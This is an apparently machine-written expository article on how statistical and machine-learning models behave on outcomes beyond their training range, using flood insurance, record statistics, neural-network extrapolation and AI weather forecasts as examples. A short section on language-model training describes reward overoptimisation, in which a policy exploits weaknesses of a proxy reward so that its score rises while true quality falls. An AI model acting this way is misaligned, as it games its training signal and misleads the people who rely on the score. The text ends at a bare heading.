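# Learned models facing outcomes beyond any value seen in training

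## Outcomes larger than anything in the training data

A learned model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted until its outputs match a set of past examples. The set is finite, so it has a largest value, and a bigger flood, a hotter day or a costlier accident may eventually occur. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies such events. In machine learning, the same problem arises in weather forecasting, in insurance and in the training of language models, where a program searches for responses with higher and higher scores.

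A hypothetical insurer has records of 1,000 flood losses, the largest of them 80 million. It uses them to build a *predictor*, a function that estimates each flood's loss from a few inputs (rainfall, river level, the number of buildings nearby). The amount actually lost is the *target*. Building the predictor also requires a *loss function*, a formula that assigns a penalty to each wrong estimate. In this term, "loss" means the penalty, not the money lost in a flood. Under squared error, the usual choice, an estimate of 10 million for a flood that cost 13 million gets a penalty of 9, and the computer looks for the predictor settings with the lowest average penalty over all 1,000 records.

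Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that the best possible predictor under squared error returns the conditional mean, which here is the average loss among all floods with the same inputs. If one flood in a hundred with a given rainfall costs 200 million and the rest cost 2 million, this predictor estimates about 4 million. A flood can therefore cost fifty times the estimate even when the model is fitted perfectly.

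The *training range* runs from the smallest target in the records to the largest, here 80 million. A *beyond-range outcome* lies outside it. *Extrapolation* means prediction where there are no training data, whether the gap is in the inputs, the outcomes or both. Neural networks and other flexible methods do well between data points. Engelke and colleagues write that these methods behave arbitrarily where data are missing, because they make almost no assumptions about the process that generated the data.

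### Three situations

The simplest case is an unfamiliar input, such as a storm that drops 400 millimetres of rain when the wettest storm in the training data dropped 250. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Dagan and colleagues, 2019) counts an example as extrapolation if at least one of its features is larger or smaller than any value it took in training. By that rule, unfamiliar inputs can be very common. If a flood predictor is trained on 1,000 records, a new flood has a 2-in-1,001 chance of falling outside the range of a given input. With 20 unrelated inputs, about 4% of new floods fall outside the range of at least one, and with 500, about 63% do. The rule also misses unfamiliar combinations of inputs. A flood with heavy rain and a low river may lie within both ranges and still resemble nothing in the training data.

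An extreme outcome can also follow from ordinary inputs. Suppose rainfall and river level are in the middle of their recorded ranges, but an embankment gives way and the loss comes to 300 million. No check on the inputs could have caught this flood. Engelke and colleagues treat this as a separate type of extrapolation, caused by a scarcity of data in the direction of the target.

Chance plays a much smaller role when a system is optimised. Suppose a planner runs a program that tries millions of layouts of houses and embankments and keeps the one with the lowest predicted loss. That prediction may well be lower than any loss on record. The layout may be superb, or the predictor may have badly underestimated its loss, and a search over millions of candidates is very effective at finding layouts with such errors.

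### How ordinary records are

The chance that a new flood loss sets a record is easy to calculate if nobody is optimising the floods and the losses are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Ties aside, each of 1,001 exchangeable losses is equally likely to be the largest, so the last one is the largest with probability 1/1,001, whatever the shape of the distribution. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) call this the stick-shuffling argument in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*.

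One in a thousand sounds negligible, but the insurer will see more than one further flood. The next 1,000 losses all stay below the old record with probability

1,000/1,001 × 1,001/1,002 × … × 1,999/2,000 = 1,000/2,000 = 1/2.

The largest of 2,000 losses is as likely to be in the second half as in the first, so an insurer that has seen 1,000 losses has a 50% chance of seeing a new record in the next 1,000. *A record-driven growth process* (Godrèche and Luck, 2008) derives the general rule that the chance of no new record between item *n* and item *k* is *n*/*k*. After 10,000 further losses, the insurer's old record therefore has about a 9% chance of still standing. The median wait for a new record is about 1,000 losses, but the mean wait is infinite because the chance of a very long wait falls off too slowly.

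The file of past losses will contain records of its own. A series of 1,000 independent values has 7.48 on average, according to *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025). *Emergence of Correlations Between Records and Maximum in Random Time Series* (Majumdar, Sabhapandit and Schehr, 2026) proves that the number of records and the size of the maximum are statistically independent for independent draws from any continuous distribution. A file with twelve records is therefore no more likely to have an unusually large maximum than a file of the same length with fewer. The result fails once a fixed share of the entries are exactly zero, like dry days in a rainfall series. Record-counting does not measure size, so the figure of 1/1,001 is the same whether the next record is 81 million or 8 billion.

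An upward trend breaks exchangeability and makes new records more likely. Franke and colleagues give an exact formula for one bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, when its centre moves up by a constant amount *c* at each step (in units of the distribution's scale). The chance that item *n* is a record is then (1 − e^(−*c*)) / (1 − e^(−*nc*)). If the centre drifts up by one unit, roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation, per 1,000 losses, the chance that loss 1,001 is a record rises from 1 in 1,001 to about 1 in 630. The chance of at least one new record in the next 1,000 losses rises from 50% to 73%. With ten times that drift, a new record in those 1,000 losses is almost certain.

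Real weather records are also being broken more often than they would be in a stable climate. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (Wergen, Hense and Krug, 2012) describes an analysis of European stations for 1976–2005, in which a station recorded an average of 17 daily heat records a year, 5 of them due to warming. The other 12 are about what the 1/*n* rule gives for 365 calendar days, each with a 30-year history. The effect has grown since. Fischer and colleagues find that all-time daily heat records on land were more than four times as frequent in 2016–2024 as in a stable climate. Daily rainfall records, which are more directly relevant to floods, were more than 40% more frequent.

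### How far past the old record

The size of the next record depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that governs rare large values. A tail is *heavy* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. Suppose that exactly one loss in 1,000 exceeds 80 million, and compare an exponential tail with a power law in which each doubling of the loss divides its probability by four:

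| Loss above | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 160 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 320 million | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

If the tail is exponential, the next record averages about 92 million, modestly above the current one. If it follows a power law, the next record averages 160 million, and one in four new records exceeds that. Fischer and colleagues use the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard approximation for excesses over a high threshold. They show that even in a stable climate, the margin by which new records exceed old ones tends to grow over time if the tail is heavy, stays constant if it is exponential, and shrinks if there is a finite maximum.

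Franke and colleagues found that a steady drift adds less to the frequency of records when the distribution is broad, because one large draw outweighs many small shifts. An insurer with heavy-tailed losses should therefore worry somewhat less about how warming changes the number of records and more about the size of the records that would occur anyway.

### Scores under optimisation

The planner's search is closely related to the training of language models, which is where the vocabulary comes from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, a *reward model* learns to give each response a numerical score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Scores of 2 and 1 imply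 a 73% probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Because only differences matter, the scale has no natural zero or ceiling. The data also contain no target scores, so the nearest thing to a training range is the span of scores that the model gives to the responses people compared.

A *policy* is the rule that chooses responses. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training shifts probability towards responses that score highly on a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality people care about. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained on this reward without constraint may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The extreme result is overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

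The common safeguard is a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Training maximises the average score minus some multiple of the divergence between the new policy and its starting point. The divergence is the sum, over all responses, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old. If a policy starts by giving responses A and B 50% each and moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If it moves to A every time, the divergence is 0.69. The penalty grows slowly with rarity, so a policy that always gives a response its starting point gave once in 1,000 tries has a divergence of only 6.9.

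The record calculation does not apply to an optimised policy because it assumes exchangeability, which requires new cases to arise in the same way as old ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the feedback data come from one distribution of responses and the optimised policy defines another. Styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare among the compared responses can become common in the policy's responses.

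### Three meanings of an unbounded consequence

People call a possible loss "unbounded" in three senses, and it pays to keep them apart.

People who call a loss *unbounded* often mean only that it has no known maximum. An insurer can't name a figure that a flood loss will never exceed. A loss can be unbounded in this strict sense and still have a well-behaved average. For example, exponentially distributed losses have no upper limit, but their mean is finite and can be estimated quite well from 1,000 records.

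An infinite expected value is a much stronger claim. Suppose every loss is at least 1 million and the chance of exceeding *x* million is 1/*x*. Half the losses fall between 1 and 2 million, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. Each band adds at least half a million to the mean, and there are infinitely many bands, so the mean is infinite. A power law has a finite mean if its exponent exceeds 1, a condition that Franke and colleagues use in their analysis of trends. The exponent is 1 in this example and 2 in the table's power law. Any actual set of losses has a finite mean, and the total value of property on a flood plain limits the damage. With a cap of 80 million, the mean in this example is 5.4 million, and with a cap of 800 million it is 7.7 million. An infinite mean in a fitted distribution is best read as a sign that the answer depends on a cap that can't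 be estimated from the data.

The remaining sense is that the loss cannot be undone, and its size hardly matters. If the insurer holds 25 million in capital and nobody will lend it more, a flood costing 30million ends the business, even though that loss is well inside the training range. The owners can lose at most what they put in, and the expected loss is finite. But good years afterwards cannot make up for the loss, because the insurer is no longer in business. Even if a model predicts average losses accurately, an insurer that sets its capital by the average can still be ruined this way.

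### Why a low held-out error says little

The standard test of a predictor is its average error on held-out data, meaning records the developer set aside before training. This test is weak for unfamiliar inputs because the held-out floods come from the same file as the training floods and mostly fall in the same range. Dubois and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions match the true one everywhere inside the training region and differ from it outside. All of these functions would get the same score on a test confined to that region.

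Unprecedented outcomes are mostly missing from the test set. If the insurer trains on 800 randomly chosen losses and tests on the other 200, the 80 million loss has a one in five chance of being in the test set. Otherwise, the test set contains no loss above the largest in training. Averaging can also hide a very large error. If a model is off by 1 million on 999 floods and by 300 million on one, its average error is only about 1.3 million. Squared error would make the large miss stand out, but only if that flood is in the test set. Theoretical guarantees that connect training error to future error offer little reassurance because, as Engelke and colleagues explain, they typically assume that new data follow the training distribution and that values are bounded or have tails about as thin as a bell curve's. In practice, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that AI models forecast record-breaking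 weather less accurately than physics-based models do (*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2025).

Dubois and colleagues argue that cases beyond the training range matter even when a large training set makes them rare, because an error there can have serious consequences. For heavy-tailed losses, the arithmetic supports this. With the power law in the table, the largest 1 in 1,000 losses, those above 80 million, account for about 3% of all the money lost. If the exponent were 1.1 instead of 2, the largest 1 in 1,000 would account for more than half.

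Held-out test data come from a different distribution than the outputs of an optimised policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test set, and how much language models improved when trained against them. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted improvement substantially better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a milder mismatch on 12 control tasks, where reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar performance. These experiments show that held-out accuracy is a weak predictor of the results of optimisation, but neither isolates scores beyond the training range, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from extreme scores. *From Approximation to Emergence*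 adds that a model with high held-out accuracy can still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts. If those failures are overestimates, optimisation will push the policy towards them.

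## What each type of model predicts outside its data

Training data alone do not determine what a model predicts outside their range, so predictions there depend heavily on the type of model. Suppose several models learn y = x² from exact, closely spaced points between x = −3 and x = 3. The targets run from 0 to 9 and average 3. Each model fits these points well and must then predict y at x = 6.

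| Method | Output at x = 6 |
| --- | --- |
| True value | 36 |
| Decision tree or nearest neighbours | at most 9 |
| Return to the training average | 3 |
| Straight line continuing the slope at the edge | 27 |

### Averages of past outcomes

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions (is x above 2.5?) and outputs the average training target of the input's group. The query x = 6 falls in the group with the largest training inputs. If that group covers 2.5 to 3, the tree outputs about 7.6. No group can average more than 9. A nearest-neighbour method averages the targets of the few closest training points, and a random forest averages many trees, so both have the same limit. An insurer that uses any of these methods on its 1,000 floods will never get an estimate above 80 million.

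Boosted trees can predict values higher than any in their training data, because each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones and the prediction is the sum of them all. Suppose ordinary floods cost 2 million, floods with heavy rain alone cost 50 million, floods with a high river alone cost 50 million, and no flood on record had both. Boosted trees that each split on a single input will learn to add 48 million for the rain and 48 million for the river to the base of 2 million, so they will predict 98 million for a flood with both. The prediction still has a ceiling, because it stops changing once every input has passed its last split point.

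*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on 100 grade-school word problems and 14 competition problems. Each problem was turned into a program that computes an answer from varying inputs. The models were trained on the rows with the lowest 80% of answers and tested on the rest. In the main test on the grade-school problems, 96% of the queries had answers above every training answer, but 82% had all their main inputs within the training range, so the test is mostly about extreme outcomes from individually ordinary inputs. One random forest and three boosted-tree methods gave the exact answer, after rounding, to at most 0.2% of queries. Only the random forest is strictly unable to exceed the training maximum, although the paper describes all four methods that way. The boosted trees can exceed it, but that clearly didn't help them here. Their typical fit was worse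 than that of a rule that always outputs the largest training answer.

### Return to a default value

A Gaussian process starts from a default value, the prior mean, and adds a correction for each training point. The size of the correction depends on a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two inputs are:

prediction at x = prior mean + a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …

The coefficients a₁, a₂, … come from the training data. With the most common kernel, similarity falls off as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. If ℓ is 1, two inputs one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two inputs three units apart have a similarity of 0.011. Far from the data, the corrections approach zero, so the prediction approaches the prior mean. Practitioners often set the prior mean to the average training target, which is 3 in the example. With a longer length scale,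 predictions return to the prior mean farther from the data, and sometimes they remain good a little way past the edge.

A Gaussian process also outputs a standard deviation, which grows away from the data but never exceeds a limit set in advance. If that limit matches the spread of the training targets, about 2.7, then the true value of 36 is 12 standard deviations above the prediction even where the standard deviation is largest, so the model assigns it almost no probability. Kernels that keep growing with distance have no such limit. A quadratic kernel, for instance, recovers x² and correctly predicts 36.

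Neural networks follow a similar formula. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends a 2020 theorem by Domingos to training methods used in practice, such as the optimiser Adam. On average, and up to a small error, a network's output equals its output before training plus a weighted sum of its errors on the training examples during training. These weights also measure similarity, but they compare how the output at each input responds to small changes in the network's settings, so two inputs can be far apart and still count as similar. The proof assumes smooth networks, which excludes the ReLU networks discussed next, but the formula suggests checking in both kinds whether the similarity fades or keeps growing far from the data.

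### Straight lines

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input, its graph is flat on one side of a kink and a sloped line on the other. The graph of a network of these units is therefore made of connected straight segments, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last kink. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so a network trained on x² up to x = 3 that fits the curve well near that edge continues along 6x − 9 and predicts 27 at x = 6.

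In this example from *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 reduced the network's error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mostly moved the kinks to better places. More data of the same kind would not make the network curve outside the range.

The standard theorem on this behaviour is older. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, consider a ray, a straight path from the origin in some direction **v**. At a point t**v** far along it, they ask how much the output f changes over a further step of length h. Their theorem states that as t grows,

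f(t**v** + h**v**) − f(t**v**) → β·h,

where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The output therefore approaches a straight line along every ray. To bring the slope within ε of β, t has to be of order 1/ε, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times the distance.

Any ReLU network's predictions eventually follow a straight line, because the network has finitely many kinks, but the last kink could be very far out. The theorem also gives the rate at which the predictions approach that line. It assumes a two-layer network, squared error and an idealised form of training called the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random settings and learns in infinitely small steps. Such a network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel that grows in proportion to distance instead of fading. Xu and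 colleagues also trained ordinary finite networks with various depths, widths and learning rates. Straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in these networks' predictions outside the training range, often from just past its edge. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) later extended the linear result to deeper networks.

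Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues also prove that, in the same idealised regime, a network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough data and its training inputs cover every direction from the origin. The insurer's raw data would not meet this condition, because rainfall and building counts are never negative. Subtracting each input's average helps only if the records then include every combination of above-average and below-average values. In the experiments, networks extrapolated much worse when some inputs were always positive or never varied.

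Many current models use GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU. Each unit is nearly flat far out on one side and nearly a straight slope on the other, but a whole network need not level off on either side. In a 64-unit network for x² studied by Rocha and colleagues, 34 units rose to the right and 30 to the left, so the output grew without limit in both directions. The same was true of 14 of 15 networks of different sizes. At x = 200, the 64-unit network's output was about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

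A neural network can extrapolate a curve better if the developer builds the curve's shape into the model. Wu and colleagues show that networks that multiply their internal signals together can extrapolate as polynomials. Under idealised training, such a network can learn x² exactly everywhere from only the points x = 1 and x = −1. A simpler method is to supply x² as an extra input. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, did this for a small ReLU network trained on x² between 0 and 1, and its predictions between 1 and 2 improved a lot. The same input would do little for a decision tree, which would still average targets from its training data. Both methods require the developer to know the shape of the curve beforehand.

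Pastore and Carnini also tried to find out where the plain network became unreliable. They trained 100 copies on different random subsets of the data and used the middle 68% of the predictions as an error bar. The bar contained the true value only up to about x = 1.25. All 100 networks predicted straight lines, so the error bar reflected uncertainty about which line to use but not about whether the relationship was linear.

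### Ceilings in the output

Some networks can't produce arbitrarily large numbers. Sigmoid units level off for large positive and negative inputs, so a network with one hidden layer of them levels off too. In the x² experiment by Rocha and colleagues, the two plateaus were near 20 and 23, well above the largest target of 9. The height of a plateau depends on how training combined the units and is not necessarily related to the training range.

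*Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) describes the usual design for binned outputs, in which a network assigns a probability to each of a finite set of values. The probability-weighted average of those values cannot exceed the highest one, so if the insurer's bins stop at 100 million, its estimates cannot go above that. The limit in practice is probably lower, because no training example falls in the bins between 80 and 100 million and training pushes their probability towards zero. Value estimates in reinforcement learning often use the same design.

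Training on other data can provide examples for the upper bins. TabPFN's developers train the network on millions of synthetic tables, and it then makes predictions for a new table without further training. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) describes the output of TabPFN's second version as a distribution over predefined bins. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, version 2.5 followed the trend past the largest training answer quite well, with a median R² of 0.76 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average correct answer). No other method designed for tables had a positive median. However, version 2.5 gave the exact answer only 7.8% of the time, and increasing the number of rows sixteenfold raised that by 0.4 percentage points. An approximate trend may be enough for an insurer's flood estimate, but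 a pricing rule requires the exact figure.

### Numbers written as text

A language model can predict a number by writing it out one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Song and Bahri describe a format with tokens for the sign, the exponent and the leading digits. With three digits for the exponent, the largest possible number is around 10⁹⁹⁹, so predictions have effectively no upper limit. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) uses a similar format and notes that developers don't need to work out a minimum or maximum target beforehand.

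For a model that writes numbers as tokens, the usual training penalty depends on the probability of the correct token and ignores numerical distance, so a wrong exponent can be penalized no more than a wrong final digit. Song and Bahri warn that such a model may still give a tiny probability to an enormous number even if the true values are bounded. If 999 sampled answers are 10 million and one is 10¹⁵, their mean is about a trillion and their median is still 10 million. Using the median removes the effect of such blunders, but it would also remove a correct prediction that one flood in a thousand is catastrophic.

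General-purpose language models retain habits from their earlier training. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) reports that two small models often wrote units, words or malformed scientific notation when their output wasn't restricted to digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) traces some numerical errors to the uneven frequency of digits in training text. Removing the neurons that favoured particular digits corrected some of these errors. Models also favour round numbers in at least some tasks. When models gave investment advice without web search in *One Size Fits None* (2026), 89–100% of the percentages they wrote were multiples of 5. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that chat-tuned models avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number, while the same kind of model before chat tuning does not. A habit found in one task may therefore be absent or reversed in another.

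A language model's assumptions about the shape of a curve can affect its predictions more than its habits with digits. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points from an unknown function and asked them to predict values elsewhere without writing out any reasoning. On bell-shaped curves, the predictions rarely exceeded about 1. Even when given no points, some models produced answers that followed simple trends, which could persist for inputs as large as 10,000. Naming the correct type of curve in the prompt improved the predictions, and naming a wrong type made them worse. The models could not always describe these tendencies, so asking a model how it extrapolates is a poor way to find out.

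If a language model finds the rule behind the data, the training range hardly matters. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the same small tables as the other methods, and it answered 39.2% of the queries exactly. It got every query right on 32 of the 100 grade-school problems and none right on 49. Its errors on those 49 were very large, with a median R² of −11.1. A program that searches for explicit formulas solved 72 of the 100 problems completely. Because the language model's answer is just a number, a user can't tell from it whether the answer is exact or far off.

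### Drift towards the best constant

The clearest results so far come from models with one or a few inputs, but an image has thousands. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as such inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards one fixed output. They call this the *optimal constant solution*, the constant output with the lowest average training loss. Under squared error, it is the average training target. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the frequency of each label in the training data. For a network that outputs both a mean and a spread, it is the mean and spread of all the training targets.

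The experiments covered eight datasets (among them photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews), three loss functions and two broad kinds of network. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new customers. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the optimal constant.

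The researchers traced the drift to shrinking internal signals. Each layer of a trained network responds mainly to a few patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so the signal weakens as it passes through the layers, and the output depends more and more on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant.

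In one exception, small changes to images of handwritten digits, designed to fool the network, made its internal signals grow and moved its outputs away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from faces, blurring a face pulled the estimate towards the constant, but speckled noise raised it, even though the noise was not designed to fool the network. The network had perhaps learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The deliberate changes are more worrying for any system under optimisation, because a search for extreme outputs favours inputs that produce large internal signals.

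Work from 2026 refines this picture. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes TabPFN-style classifiers as confident on familiar data and uncertain on shifted data, a pattern that a drift towards the label frequencies would usually produce. Rocha and colleagues accept that both the drift and the straight lines occur, but in different settings. They attribute straight lines to networks with few inputs and unrestricted outputs, and constant predictions to cases where the inputs are high-dimensional or the design limits the signals.

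### Why the lines and the constant are compatible

The same network can extrapolate along a rising line in one direction and give a constant output in another. Suppose a toy network outputs 3 + 2·max(0, x₁), and nearly all the variation in its training data was in x₁, with a second input x₂ always close to zero. At (100, 0) the output is 203, and it keeps rising in a straight line as x₁ increases. At (0, 100) the output is 3. Both points are equally far from the origin, but only the first extends a pattern the network has learned to respond to. The theorem of Xu and colleagues holds in both directions, since a constant is a straight line with slope zero.

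The images Kang and colleagues used could not go far along a ray, because pixel values have fixed limits. They became unfamiliar by changing pattern, which is like moving from x₁ to x₂. Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, so limits inside the network don't fully explain it. An insurer might meet both behaviours. If the most rainfall in the training data was 250 millimetres, an input of 400 is a longer step in a familiar direction, so a ReLU network will probably extend a line. Given a satellite image of a kind of flood absent from the training set, a network is more likely to predict something near the average.

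### An unprecedented danger can look ordinary

When a model estimates severity, returning to the average is the worst of these errors. In the x² example, a model that has returned to the average predicts 3 at x = 6, but 4 at x = 2, a much milder case within the training data. It gives 42% of the training range a higher prediction than x = 6. The tree's prediction of 7.6 is also far too low, but it ranks x = 6 level with the most severe cases in the training data, and the straight line ranks it above all of them. An alarm set to go off at predictions above 7 would therefore go off with the tree or the line, but not with the model that returns to the average.

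Rocha and colleagues similarly call a constant prediction in some respects more dangerous than a line that extrapolates without limit, because people are less likely to question a plausible, middling number. If the insurer's 1,000 losses average 5 million, an estimate of 5 million for an unprecedented flood looks reassuring. A predicted spread helps only a little, because it approaches the spread of past losses, which gives no information about losses ten times larger.

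The drift toward a constant can be useful if the developer chooses the constant well. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for naming the correct class of an image, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained on the same images. The insurer could train its model to estimate the 99th percentile of losses instead of the mean. The best constant would then be roughly the tenth-largest loss on record, which is far more cautious than the mean but still below 80 million. Kang and colleagues did not test a loss function of this kind.

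## Tests on record-breaking weather and exceptional materials and proteins

Weather forecasting has produced the largest tests of learned models on outcomes beyond their training range. Forecasters archive their forecasts along with the weather that followed, and local records are constantly broken somewhere on Earth. Physics-based models compute each new state of the atmosphere from equations of motion. AI weather models learn from past weather to predict the next state, usually six or twelve hours ahead, and repeat that step to forecast about ten days ahead. Most of them learn from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model.

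AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on scores averaged over all days, according to a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. Whether they also do so for unprecedented weather is much more contested.

### Records broken in 2020

The main evidence against AI models comes from *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their 2025 work. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each of 244,450 land cells and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, and counted any 2020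 value beyond the matching extreme as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of separate events is far smaller.

Over all days in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every *lead time*, the interval between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes. The gap was widest at short lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in training.

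The cap is not absolute. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) counted the records that the same models predicted for 2020, using a coarser grid and local records set in 1979–2019. Two days ahead, GraphCast predicted a temperature above the local record 3,888 times, whereas a model that could not exceed the record would have predicted none. ERA5 contains 7,754 such cases.

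Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast, which its developers had trained further on the European Centre's own weather data from 2016 to 2021. Those years include the test year, 2020, so the model had already been trained on that year's records. HRES still beat it on records, so a limit set by the largest value in training can't fully explain why this version did worse.

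### Why judging only extreme outcomes misleads

Some of the growing underprediction would appear even with a perfect model, because the test selects days by how extreme they turned out to be. A weather model trained on squared error tends to predict the average of the futures it considers possible. Suppose a model does this perfectly and forecasts 30 °C, with actual temperatures normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Over all such days, the average error is zero. But the days that turned out hotter than 32 °C average 32.37 °C, so on those days the forecast is 2.37 °C too cool on average.

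| Outcomes kept | Share of all outcomes | Average shortfall of a perfect mean forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1 standard deviation above the forecast | 15.9% | 1.53 |
| More than 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 |
| More than 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 |

The general formula for the shortfall is φ(k)/(1 − Φ(k)), where k is the cut-off in standard deviations, φ is the height of the normal curve at k and Φ is the probability of a value below k. The shortfall rises almost in a straight line as k increases, much like the errors Zhang and colleagues plotted, even though this forecast has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that if the forecaster's information is held fixed, a perfect mean forecast falls short on outcomes selected for exceeding a threshold, and raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. Real curves combine data from many places and days, so they need not be this smooth.

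Judging forecasts only on cases where the outcome was extreme can also reward forecasters who always predict extremes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated outcomes of which only a third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster made perfect use of the predictable part, and another, the "extremist", added 2.5 standard deviations to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12.

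This doesn't invalidate the 2020 result, because HRES was tested on the same selected records and did better on them. The simulations by Lerch and colleagues also show that the dilemma weakens when outcomes are easy to predict. Weather is most predictable at short lead times, where HRES had its largest advantage.

Another objection, from Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, is that HRES and AI models trained on squared error produce different kinds of forecast. HRES computes one physically possible future, while the AI models output an average of many. An average is smoother than any single future and crosses record levels less often, which probably explains some of the records missing from the AI forecasts.

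It does not explain the milder intensities, though. If HRES were one random draw from the futures that the AI model averages, it would be unrelated to which future came true. On days that ended up more than 2 standard deviations above the average, it would fall short by the same 2.37 standard deviations on average, with a larger squared error. Wessel and colleagues report that in 2022 HRES was above the average of a physics-based ensemble for more than 80% of heat records. A random draw from a symmetric spread would be above it about half the time. HRES must therefore have had better information, a general tendency to forecast higher values, or a standard of truth that favoured it.

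The standard of truth matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against its own *analysis*, the estimate of current weather from which each forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the records that ERA5 identified in 2020 and scored every model against both. These are the typical (root mean square) errors two days ahead:

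| Records and standard of truth | GraphCast | HRES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat, against ERA5 | 1.42 °C | 2.27 °C |
| Heat, against the HRES analysis | 1.40 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Wind, against ERA5 | 1.59 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Wind, against the HRES analysis | 1.51 m/s | 1.16 m/s |

For both heat and cold, whether HRES or the AI models do better depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. HRES does better on wind whichever dataset is used, and it also beats Pangu-Weather and FuXi there, so wind is the strongest evidence against these AI models. However, on days when both HRES and an AI model predicted a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5.

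### A score that keeps the ordinary days

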